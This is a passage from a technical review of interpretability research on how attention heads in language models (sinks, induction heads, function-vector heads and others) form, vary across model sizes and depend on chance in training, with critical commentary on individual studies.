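The first two layers had no sink heads at any checkpoint, and Xu concludes that the architecture prevents them there. That can't be true of every model, because the Gemma head that detects apostrophes is in the first layer and attends to the opening marker by default. Massive activations offer a simpler explanation. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's hidden state becomes unusually large only after the second layer, so the first two layers have no such signal to use.

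### Sinks and induction heads

Xu argues that sinks and induction heads form in separate transitions. OLMo had at least three induction heads after 23 billion training tokens but did not have sinks in half its heads until 264 billion, about 11 times as many. OLMoE reached the same milestones at 20 billion and 419 billion tokens, a 21-fold difference.

These figures compare the start of one process with the halfway point of another. OLMoE already had some sink heads at 20 billion tokens, its earliest available checkpoint. Pythia first had both induction heads and a substantial share of sink heads at 6 billion tokens. A clear delay between the first induction heads and the first sink heads is therefore visible only in OLMo.

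The two patterns also develop differently after they appear. Using a stricter selectivity cut-off of 50, Xu found that the number of sink heads grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and reports that no head ever lost its sink. (Elsewhere, Xu dates OLMo's first sink to 10 billion tokens, which conflicts with the count of zero at 52 billion unless that head did lose it.)

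The set of induction heads changed much more. In each model, only about a third of the heads that were in either the first or the final group were in both. In OLMoE, the selectivities of the two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. In OLMo, heads joined the group and none left.

Some induction heads turned into sink heads. In Pythia, ablating three such heads lowered accuracy on repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points when the heads first formed, but made no meaningful difference at the end of training. In OLMoE, one former induction head instead began attending to the previous occurrence of the current token. Ablating it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large loss given that the model's accuracy was only about 4 to 5 per cent.

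This supports the view that a head attending to a sink contributes little at that moment. It doesn't show that the head is useless, because Xu tested only one task. Gemma's apostrophe head would also look inactive on text without apostrophes.

### Models without sinks

If sinks give heads a way to do nothing, a model with another way to do nothing shouldn't need them. Gu and colleagues tested this by giving each head a learned key that doesn't belong to any token, with a value fixed at zero. The attention weight of token i becomes

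weight of i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^b + the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all tokens j)

where s is a token's score and b is the learned key's score. The weights of the real tokens can now add up to less than 1. In the 60-million-parameter model, the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from 18 per cent to zero, while 73 per cent had one at the learned key. The loss was almost unchanged, at 3.72 instead of 3.73, and the massive activations disappeared.

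The researchers then replaced the zero value with a fixed vector and increased its norm. As the norm grew, heads stopped using the learned key and attended to the first token again. This is strong causal evidence that heads attend to a sink because doing so adds little to the hidden state.

Learned keys move the sink out of the text, but other designs remove it. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Sinks almost disappeared, and the loss was 3.70. When the researchers rescaled these weights to add up to 1, sinks returned in 30 per cent of heads, so this constraint is a major cause of sinks. In models with 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention again nearly eliminated sinks but had a slightly higher loss than softmax (3.10 compared with 3.07).

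Qiu and colleagues kept softmax and added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. The gate depends on the current token's hidden state, so the head can attend normally and then suppress the result. They tested it in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens:

| Model | Attention to the first token | Largest activation (average over layers) | Perplexity | Score on MMLU |
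|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 | 58.8 |
| Gated | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 | 60.8 |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 | 60.1 |

The gated model performed better and had hardly any attention sinks. It also had more parameters, but adding parameters in other ways improved performance less. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, a similar gate kept attention to the first token low throughout training.

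The better scores don't prove that sinks are harmful, because the gate that couldn't close fully left the sinks in place and still improved perplexity and the MMLU score. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the extra non-linear step, which lets a head compute more complex functions.

Removing sinks may help more with very long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained standard and gated versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. At that length, the two versions scored almost the same on a long-text benchmark, 79.5 and 79.8. When the researchers extended both to 128,000 tokens without further training, the standard version scored 31.7 and the gated version 58.8. The researchers suggest that sinks adapt poorly to this kind of extension, but they don't have a theory that establishes it.

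*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove that sinks are necessary for what it calls trigger-conditional tasks. This needn't conflict with these experiments, because they changed the standard attention head. Together, the paper and the experiments suggest that models need some way for a head to add nothing, and that the first token serves this purpose when the architecture provides no other way.

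## Attention heads compared across model sizes

Induction heads and attention sinks occur in both small and large language models, but larger models might depend on different heads, or have heads that smaller models lack. Researchers have looked for these differences by ablating the same types of head in models of many sizes, and by examining the heads behind abilities that only large models seem to have.

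### Function-vector heads

A prompt can demonstrate a task without naming it. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a capable model continues with "slow". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a small number of attention heads encode which task the examples demonstrate. The sum of these heads' outputs is a function vector, a list of numbers that can make the model perform the task without any examples.

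The researchers find these heads by patching:

1. They run the model on prompts with correct examples and average each head's output for each task.
2. They shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small". The model can then no longer reliably infer the task.
3. They run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

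A head's score on one prompt is therefore

score = P(correct answer with the replacement) − P(correct answer without it)

If the replacement raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scores 0.15. The heads with the highest average scores across tasks are function-vector heads. A high score shows that a head is sufficient to restore part of the behaviour, not that it is necessary.

Todd and colleagues used the top 10 heads in GPT-J and up to 100 in larger models. They inserted the function vectors about a third of the way through the layers and tested six tasks, such as finding antonyms and translating words into French. They counted only questions the model could answer after ten correct examples.

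| Model | Training tokens | Accuracy with no examples | With function vector | Accuracy with shuffled examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 402 billion | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 472 billion | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Function vectors worked best in the largest model, Llama 2, but they worked no better in GPT-NeoX than in GPT-J, which has less than a third as many parameters. Llama 2 was also trained on more than four times as much text as the others, so its size may not explain the better results.

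### Which heads matter more in larger models

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. It uses 45 tasks, 26 to score the heads for the ablations and 19 to measure accuracy. Each prompt contains ten worked examples.

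The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. The scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

A simple ablation is misleading because removing the strongest induction heads also removes some function-vector heads, which encode the task. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations while leaving the top 2 per cent of the other type in place. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types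 mattered about equally.

This is good evidence that larger models rely mainly on function-vector heads to learn tasks from worked examples. Kapl and colleagues found a similar division of labour in their 3-billion-parameter model. But the ranking depends on the measure. When Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score instead, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as the models grew.

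The result is less certain for the smallest model, Pythia 70M. It has only 48 heads, so the top 2 per cent is a single head, compared with about 20 in a model with 1,024. If Pythia 70M's second- and third-best function-vector heads also rank highly for induction, removing its induction heads would remove them too, and the two types could seem equally important even if they weren't.

Function-vector heads also don't get steadily stronger as models grow. Yin and Steinhardt found the highest scores in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, and very low scores in both Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B. They suggest that Pythia 70M might be too small for these heads to develop, but that can't explain the low scores in Llama 2 7B, which has a hundred times as many parameters.

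They also suggest that the size of each head matters. The heads in Pythia 1B have 256 dimensions, while those in some models of similar size have only 64. Inserting function vectors recovered most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B, whose heads are small for a model of its size. The method worked in smaller models, so a threshold in parameter count would not explain this failure.

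In these results, the relative importance of the two types of head shifts over a hundredfold range of parameter counts, with no abrupt change at any size. The Pythia models provide the cleanest comparison, because GPT-2 and Llama 2 were trained on different text.

### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from each Pythia model. Induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 (2 billion tokens), and their scores rose sharply before levelling off. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens), and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. Eight checkpoints are too few to show exactly how sharp either change was, but the two clearly differ.

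Accuracy on the worked examples began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared. Function-vector heads therefore can't explain the first improvement, though they might explain why accuracy kept rising.

Many function-vector heads started as induction heads. Early in training, they had induction scores comparable to those of heads that stayed induction heads. Their induction scores then fell while their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. The strongest induction heads at the end of training had low function-vector scores throughout.

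They propose two explanations. Induction might help a model learn a more effective mechanism that later replaces it. Alternatively, these heads might perform both functions, and their induction scores might fall because they divide their attention between more purposes. The second explanation implies that function-vector heads with little induction behaviour should matter less, but removing those heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The first does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Removing induction heads during training could test the first explanation by showing whether function-vector heads still develop.

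Yin and Steinhardt suspect that function-vector heads compute something more abstract than induction heads do, partly because function-vector heads form later in training and in slightly deeper layers, but they call this speculation. Even if they are right, this more abstract computation would not be unique to large models.

### Answer-letter heads in Chinchilla

Some abilities do seem to appear only in large models. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. To do this, a model must work out which answer is correct and then give its letter. The researchers scored three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU, once by the letter and once by the text of the answer:

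| Parameters | Correct letter | Correct text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model could sometimes recognise the right answer but could not name its letter. When the researchers then gave the models questions that required no knowledge, such as which of four options matches a given word, only the largest model did better than chance.

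Both smaller models had a loss of about 1.39 nats (ln 4), the same as a model that divides its probability equally among the four letters. They had learned to respond with one of the letters but not which one was correct. Because loss is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain why these two models seem to lack the ability.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers traced the ability to attention heads that select the answer's letter:

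1. One group of heads attends from the end of the prompt to the text of the correct answer and gathers information about it.
2. The answer-letter heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call "correct letter" heads, use that information to attend to the matching letter and increase its score.
3. Some later heads seem to amplify the result.

The letter B comes before the text of option B, so the hidden state at B can't contain that text. The answer-letter heads seem instead to attend based on something like "the second item in the list".

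This description is only partly right, because the heads combine a fairly general representation of list position with something specific to the letters A, B, C and D. When the researchers replaced those letters with random capital letters, a simplified version of the heads' queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the loss it should have. When they used numbers instead, the model performed poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

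Individual answer-letter heads are also only part of the mechanism. The researchers identified 32 heads and 13 MLPs that together produced 80 per cent of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. Patching all 45 components recovered most of the model's performance on the selected MMLU topics. Some of the heads attended mostly to one letter, whichever answer was correct.

The ability to answer multiple-choice questions differs sharply between 7 and 70 billion parameters, but there is no model in between. Lieberum and colleagues analysed the heads only in the largest model, so a weak version could exist in the smaller ones. They think the ability emerged late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently difficult. Du and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that eventually did better than guessing on MMLU, which supports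 this explanation.

### Symbol-abstraction heads

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that represent a word's role separately from the word itself. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third:

lamp river lamp
stone glove stone
cloud apple …

Each example follows the pattern ABA, so the answer is "cloud". Under the pattern ABB, it would be "apple". The model was right 95 per cent of the time, even though the words were random and it couldn't rely on familiar associations.

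The researchers describe three types of head:

- Symbol-abstraction heads, in early layers, attend from the third word of an example to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on the word's role, A or B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, attend to the ends of the earlier examples and predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

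To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues patched heads between prompts where the same word had different roles. Both "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp" end in "lamp", but "lamp" is A in the first and B in the second. If a head's output represents the role, moving it from one prompt to the other should push the model towards the other pattern's answer. A few heads had this effect. Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any type quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while the researchers had to ablate almost all of the low-scoring heads to do the same.

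At least one of these types is probably not new. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads are essentially the same as function-vector heads, and function vectors also work in much smaller models. A head's symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with its function-vector score, but only 0.13 with its prefix-matching score. The heads' outputs were not perfectly abstract, since they retained some information about the particular words.

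Results from a single model with 70 billion parameters can't show how large a model must be to develop symbol-abstraction heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models with the same settings as the smallest GPT-2 on a similar task. Three heads in the first layer showed the same attention pattern and represented the role largely independently of the word, but the rest of the mechanism was different. These models kept the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the hidden state, and the rule determined which part reached the output.

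Li and Webb then tested what made the models learn roles. They swapped a word's role in the example using the average difference between the hidden states for roles A and B. The flip rate is how often this changed the model's answer to the one the other rule required. A high rate means the model relies on an abstract representation of the role.

| Change in training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| From 200 to 100,000 different examples | From near 0% to 100% |
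| From 100 to 500 different words | From 5% to nearly 100% |
| From 2 to 10 rules, with 100 words | From 5% to 95% |
| From words that can take either role to words that always take the same one | From 98% to near 0% |

Changing the data thus produced a contrast as stark as one might expect between a small and a large model. In both cases, the models had usually learned the task. For example, those trained on 100 words and two rules generalised to new examples, but relied on simpler statistics rather than roles. When Li and Webb continued training these small models, the flip rate later rose sharply.

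Networks made only of MLPs also learned to represent roles in this way, so the ability doesn't require attention heads. The experiments show that a small transformer can develop symbol-abstraction heads, but they don't show that small language models usually do, because all these networks were trained only on the artificial task. A small language model trained on ordinary text might not see enough suitable examples, or might use its limited capacity for something more useful.

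### Heads that recur across sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) argues that circuits, the groups of heads and MLPs that perform a task, remain consistent during training and across model sizes.

Successor heads are specialised heads that recur across models. They make the next item in a familiar order a more likely prediction, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", and also work on numbers and months. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found in *Successor Heads* that these heads use similar internal features in language models of different architectures and sizes. The features track a number's remainder after division by 10, so 4, 14 and 24 share a feature. The heads also help to predict such sequences in the models' training data, though they have other functions.

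Induction heads offer a comparison of how many heads a mechanism needs. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, counted heads with an induction selectivity of at least 50, using the same kind of random sequences as in the study of attention sinks. Xu then ablated them and measured how often the model predicted the correct token:

| Model | Total heads | Induction heads | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
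|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style 124M | 144 | 3 to 6 | 16.1% | 0.85% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 4 | 4.80% | 0% |

(In the smallest model, only three of the six heads that Xu removed were induction heads.)

Between 3 and 11 heads account for nearly all of the measured ability in models ranging from 124 million parameters to the 1 billion that OLMoE uses per token. Ablating previous-token heads also nearly eliminated this ability in the three largest models, as expected if all three use the usual two-step mechanism.

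Xu concludes that the number of induction heads grows more slowly than the total number of heads. The two Pythia models don't clearly support this, because the 410M model has three times as many heads as the 1B model and nearly four times as many induction heads. The count also depends on the cut-off. Lowering it to 10 increases the number of induction heads in Pythia 1B from 3 to 11.

A bigger problem is that four of the five models were right less than 5 per cent of the time before ablation, so ablation could lower their accuracy only slightly. Ablating random heads in Pythia 1B had erratic effects, with accuracy ranging from 0.65 to 28.3 per cent across eight selections. The experiment is therefore better evidence that induction heads exist at every size than that their number stays small.

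Xu also reports that 17 to 19 per cent of heads have an identifiable specialised role in models with 124 to 410 million parameters. But Xu classified only the top-ranked 21 per cent of heads in each model, so the share could not have been higher. By another method, the share was 18 per cent in two Pythia models but ranged from 5 to 27 per cent in the three larger models.

### Architecture or size?

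Models of different sizes often differ in design too. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Pythia gives every head its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values to save memory.

Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance on a task had fallen by 80 per cent. The tasks were continuing a repeated sequence, recalling facts, and naming the recipient when one of two people gives the other something. In the last task, for example, "Anna and Tom sat down to eat, and Tom passed the salt to" should end with "Anna".

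| Model | Ablations for names | Ablations for repeated tokens | Ablations for facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The number of ablations a task can withstand varies far more between model families than within them, so parameter count is a poor guide to it. Grouped-query attention may not be the cause, since Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and that a proper test would require matched models with and without grouped-query attention.

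The number of ablations may not be comparable between Qwen2.5 and Pythia. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, six heads share each value, so removing one value affects all six. If each ablation removed a shared value, six ablations could disable up to 36 heads, more than the 22 removed from Pythia 1.4B.

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for names and facts was in the first layer. Damage there might disrupt all of the model's processing rather than one mechanism. In a 51-million-parameter model, Xu found that removing all the heads in the first layer raised the general loss from 1.71 to 3.96.

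Venkatesh nevertheless reports a "phase transition" in factual recall between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Removing all the heads in the first layer lowered accuracy by 36 per cent in the smaller model and by 97 per cent in the larger one. However, the comparison uses only one training run at each size, with no model in between. Venkatesh also states in one place that disrupting factual recall in the smaller model takes eight ablations, and in another that it takes one.

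The threshold that Pythia also seems to show on repeated sequences probably comes from Venkatesh's test, not from the size of the model. Venkatesh found working induction heads at 1.4 billion parameters but none at 160 million. However, Xu removed almost all of Pythia 160M's ability on a similar task by ablating just two heads, and all ten of the 160-million-parameter models that Baherwani and colleagues tested could continue a repeated sequence.

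## Chance in training

Most comparisons between model sizes, including Venkatesh's, use one training run per size, which can mislead if chance affects whether a run acquires an ability. Suppose each run either acquires the ability or doesn't, and larger models acquire it more often. The probability of acquiring it could then rise gradually with size, even though a chart with one run per size shows a sudden jump.

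### One run per size

Suppose that 10 per cent of small models, 50 per cent of medium ones and 90 per cent of large ones acquire an attention pattern, and a researcher trains one model of each size. If the runs are independent, the probability that only the large model succeeds is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405. The other combinations work the same way:

| Small | Medium | Large | Probability | What the chart shows |
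|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 40.5% | A jump between medium and large |
| no | yes | yes | 40.5% | A jump between small and medium |
| yes | yes | yes | 4.5% | The pattern at every size |
| no | no | no | 4.5% | The pattern at no size |
| any other combination | | | 10% | A model that has the pattern and a larger one that lacks it |

The researcher sees a clean jump 81 per cent of the time. If two researchers do this independently and both see a clean jump, they place it at different model sizes half the time. With 20 runs per size, they would expect about 2, 10 and 18 successes at the three sizes, and the gradual rise would be obvious.

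### Scores with two peaks

The example assumes that runs either succeed or fail, with little in between. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. The researchers tested the models on 40-digit numbers. They varied the width from 1 to 12 heads per layer and, separately, the depth from 1 to 12 layers.

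At many model sizes, the scores clustered into two groups, with some runs solving many of the longer sums and others almost none. As the models grew, the most common score jumped at a particular size. The average score rose more gradually, and so did the share of runs with at least 20 per cent accuracy, except for a sharper change between two and three layers.

A threshold remained, but at a smaller model size than a single run would usually show. Highly successful runs suddenly appeared once models had three layers or, in the experiments on width, two heads per layer, while the most common score jumped only at larger sizes. Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which successful runs first appear as the minimum capacity for the task. However, even 200 failures in 200 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, so some models below this threshold might occasionally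 succeed.

The researchers also trained models to count from one number to another, using 250 seeds at each size. When they followed a single seed number across sizes, the curve for seed 93 jumped suddenly and the curve for seed 205 was nearly straight. They chose these two as the most extreme examples. Models of different sizes don't have related starting weights even when they share a seed, so each curve is effectively a series of independent draws.

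On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then recovered as the models became wider. Fewer runs succeeded at the intermediate widths, but the successful ones kept improving. A researcher with one run per width could easily have concluded that wider models lose the ability to count.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the two peaks. Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, which changes continuously as a model improves. The results still formed two groups on the addition task, and two less distinct groups on the counting task.

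### Language models and grammar

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5 models that were already trained. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news articles and MMLU questions. They report 80 random seeds for each mixture, but their appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

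When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10 per cent, some runs scored near zero and others scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all runs scored around or above 25 per cent. Guessing a letter gives 25 per cent, so the runs near zero had failed to produce valid answers. The runs therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format, rather than in what they knew.

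When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the training data, every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above chance. The larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so size may not be the cause of the difference between them. The split among the smaller models is better established because it also appeared in their loss on MMLU, although their loss on the training data had a single peak.

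In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead would start the question with "Doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules. Across 80 random seeds, three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on questions that distinguish the rules. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero. The deeper models applied a rule more consistently, and chance affected which rule they learned.

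### Fifty Pythia runs

Zhao and colleagues measured models' abilities but not their attention patterns. Baherwani and colleagues connected the two using the training runs that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released in *PolyPythias*. Each of the five model sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) has nine new runs and one original. The new runs differ in both their starting weights and how the training text was shuffled into batches. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the starting weights, but the two causes can't be separated using these models.

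The researchers used four tasks:

- Copying: continue a repeated sequence of numbers.
- In-context repetition: complete a word that occurred earlier in the prompt, such as "atten" followed by "tion".
- Pattern completion: give the next number in a numbered list.
- Indirect object identification: name the recipient, as in Venkatesh's tests.

A model has an ability if its final checkpoint gives the correct next token the highest probability. The ability emerges when the model first does this during training. To find that point, the researchers repeatedly halved the range of checkpoints that could contain it, then took the midpoint between the first correct checkpoint and the one before it. This method works only if models keep an ability once they gain it, which the researchers report they did.

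On all four tasks, larger models acquired the ability earlier on average. Runs that never succeed have no point of emergence, so averaging only the successful runs understates the delay in small models. The tasks also differed in difficulty. In-context repetition appeared early even in smaller models, but runs with about as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 often failed to learn indirect object identification.

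Ten runs per size can reveal large differences but can't measure success rates precisely. All ten runs at 160 million parameters succeeded at copying, but that would happen about one time in twenty even if the true success rate were only 74 per cent.

### Patching attention into an earlier checkpoint

To test whether attention patterns cause these jumps, Baherwani and colleagues moved them from a model that could do a task into an earlier version of the same model:

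1. They took the first checkpoint that gave the correct answer and the checkpoint just before it.
2. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and saved each head's attention weights.
3. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replaced one head's attention weights with the saved ones, and measured how much the probability of the correct token changed. They repeated this for every head.
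4. They discarded heads that seemed to be turning into attention sinks. These were heads whose attention to the first token rose for every token in the prompt.
5. They ranked the remaining heads and patched the top 16 together.

The earlier checkpoint then showed the ability before it would have appeared naturally. Patching more heads strengthened the effect, so the ability depended on several heads. For copying, these included a previous-token head and a head that attended to the token to be copied. Both had spread their attention almost evenly one checkpoint earlier.

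The earlier checkpoint still used its own value vectors and MLPs, so it could already use the relevant information once its heads attended to the right tokens. This is strong evidence that it mainly lacked the right attention patterns. But the researchers selected the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so those heads would probably help less on a new one.

Sometimes attention shifts from one word to another rather than forming a new pattern. In indirect object identification, one head gave a lot of weight to the wrong name, "John", before the jump. Afterwards, most of that weight had moved to "Mary", the correct answer.

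The sink filter leaves part of the mechanism unexplained. Baherwani and colleagues report that many of the heads with the largest effects behaved like sinks, especially at early checkpoints. Acting as sinks might have helped simply by stopping these heads from interfering with the others, but the researchers did not test this. Their chance estimates for the copying task imply that the filter left only about 120 to 270 of the 384 heads in the 410M models.

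### How abrupt were the jumps?

The test sets a threshold by requiring the correct token to rank first, but the probability of that token also jumped. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post about the experiments, describes a 410M run in which the probability stayed near zero for most of training and then quickly rose to about 0.6. This answers much of the argument that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric.

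Probability can exaggerate a change because, like attention weights, it comes from a softmax. Going from an even guess among 50,000 tokens to a probability of 1 per cent raises the log-odds by 6.2, while going from 1 to 60 per cent raises them by only 5.0. Yet the second increase accounts for almost all the visible change on an ordinary chart of probability.

The spacing of the checkpoints also limits how precisely anyone can time the jump. After step 1,000, they are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. That gap is only 0.7 per cent of training, but it is nearly as long as the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

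### Do different prompts use the same heads?

Each task in the main experiment consisted of a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried other prompts for the copying task, the same model could start solving them at different times. All ten 410M runs had solved the original prompt, but only seven solved every prompt. The success rate therefore depends partly on the choice of prompt.

For those seven runs, the researchers compared the 16 most important heads on different prompts. They measured overlap by dividing the number of heads in both lists by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.229, or about 6 shared heads out of 16. The overlap expected by chance was 0.048, or 1 or 2 shared heads.

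The overlap varied widely between runs. It was 0.455 in the original run, where the lists shared ten heads, but only 0.067 in another run, where they shared two. In most runs, a common group of heads helped with copying, but many of the important heads differed from prompt to prompt. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that some parts of the model may detect when to copy while others do the copying, and that a model may learn these two abilities at different times.

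### Patterns that arrive on schedule

Some attention patterns appear at nearly the same time in every run. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured attention to the previous token in nine Pythia runs at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In every run, the strongest previous-token head emerged at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes.

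Larger models developed the pattern slightly earlier and more steeply, and their strongest heads reached higher attention weights. Part of this difference could come from choosing the strongest head, since larger models have more heads to choose from. The shared training schedule may also have synchronised the runs, because the learning rate increased during the first 1,430 steps.

When Aoyama and colleagues trained models with three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length, the point at which induction heads formed also varied little between seeds. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), all four runs of a small model developed both previous-token heads and induction heads. Two runs had one of each type, and the other two had two of each.

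These results are compatible with the unpredictable timing of copying if copying needs more than a basic induction head. Baherwani and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They trained new 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, which should be long enough for induction heads to form. None of the models could copy the number sequence, though the researchers think the different training text may be responsible. Chance may have less influence on patterns that help with a lot of ordinary text, so that they arrive more predictably than combinations of heads that models rarely need.

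Where a pattern forms is less predictable than when. In Trott's 14M models, the strongest previous-token heads were in the third layer in some runs and the fourth in others. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues retrained small models up to 50 times and compared each head with the most similar head in the same layer of each other run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were the least consistent, especially in deeper models. Heads in those layers also differed more from one another, which makes a close match harder to find.

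### Similar scores, different answers

Runs with similar average scores may have learned different abilities. Van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, and the clearest exceptions were two 410M runs whose training loss spiked suddenly. But runs agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

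*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five runs at each Pythia size. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs became more alike as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they became less alike as they started to use context, even though each run was getting better at predicting text. The first attention patterns form during this same period. Runs of the larger models then slowly became more alike again, while runs of the smallest hardly did.

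### Why larger models might succeed more often

One explanation is that a larger model has more heads that might find the right pattern. If each of H heads independently has a probability q of finding it, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᴴ

If each head independently has a 1 per cent chance (q) of learning the pattern, and the model needs only one head to learn it, a model with 48 heads succeeds 38 per cent of the time and a model with 384 heads succeeds 98 per cent of the time. Real heads aren't independent, because they learn from the same text and some abilities need several heads to work together. The calculation still shows how a larger model could be much more reliable without any single head being better at learning.

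*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) provides evidence for this explanation in networks without attention. The researchers trained a network with 100 hidden units, kept the five with the largest weights, and reset those five to their starting values. When trained alone, these five learned the task quickly, while most random groups of five did not. The successful units had lucky starting values, and a wider network is more likely to contain such units.

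Chance may also matter above 410 million parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Substantial differences remained when the researchers fixed the order of the training data and varied only the starting weights. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was relatively stable across seeds, so it would not have revealed these differences. However, differences in benchmark accuracy could come from any part of the model, not just its attention heads.

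## Why sparse attention is learned abruptly

In sparse attention, a head puts most of its weight on a few tokens, as previous-token heads and induction heads do. The leading explanation for why these patterns form so quickly once they start is that a head and the layers that use its output can each learn only as fast as the other allows. Chance can explain why one training run finds a pattern earlier than another run does, but not why the pattern then forms so quickly.

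### Two parts that wait for each other

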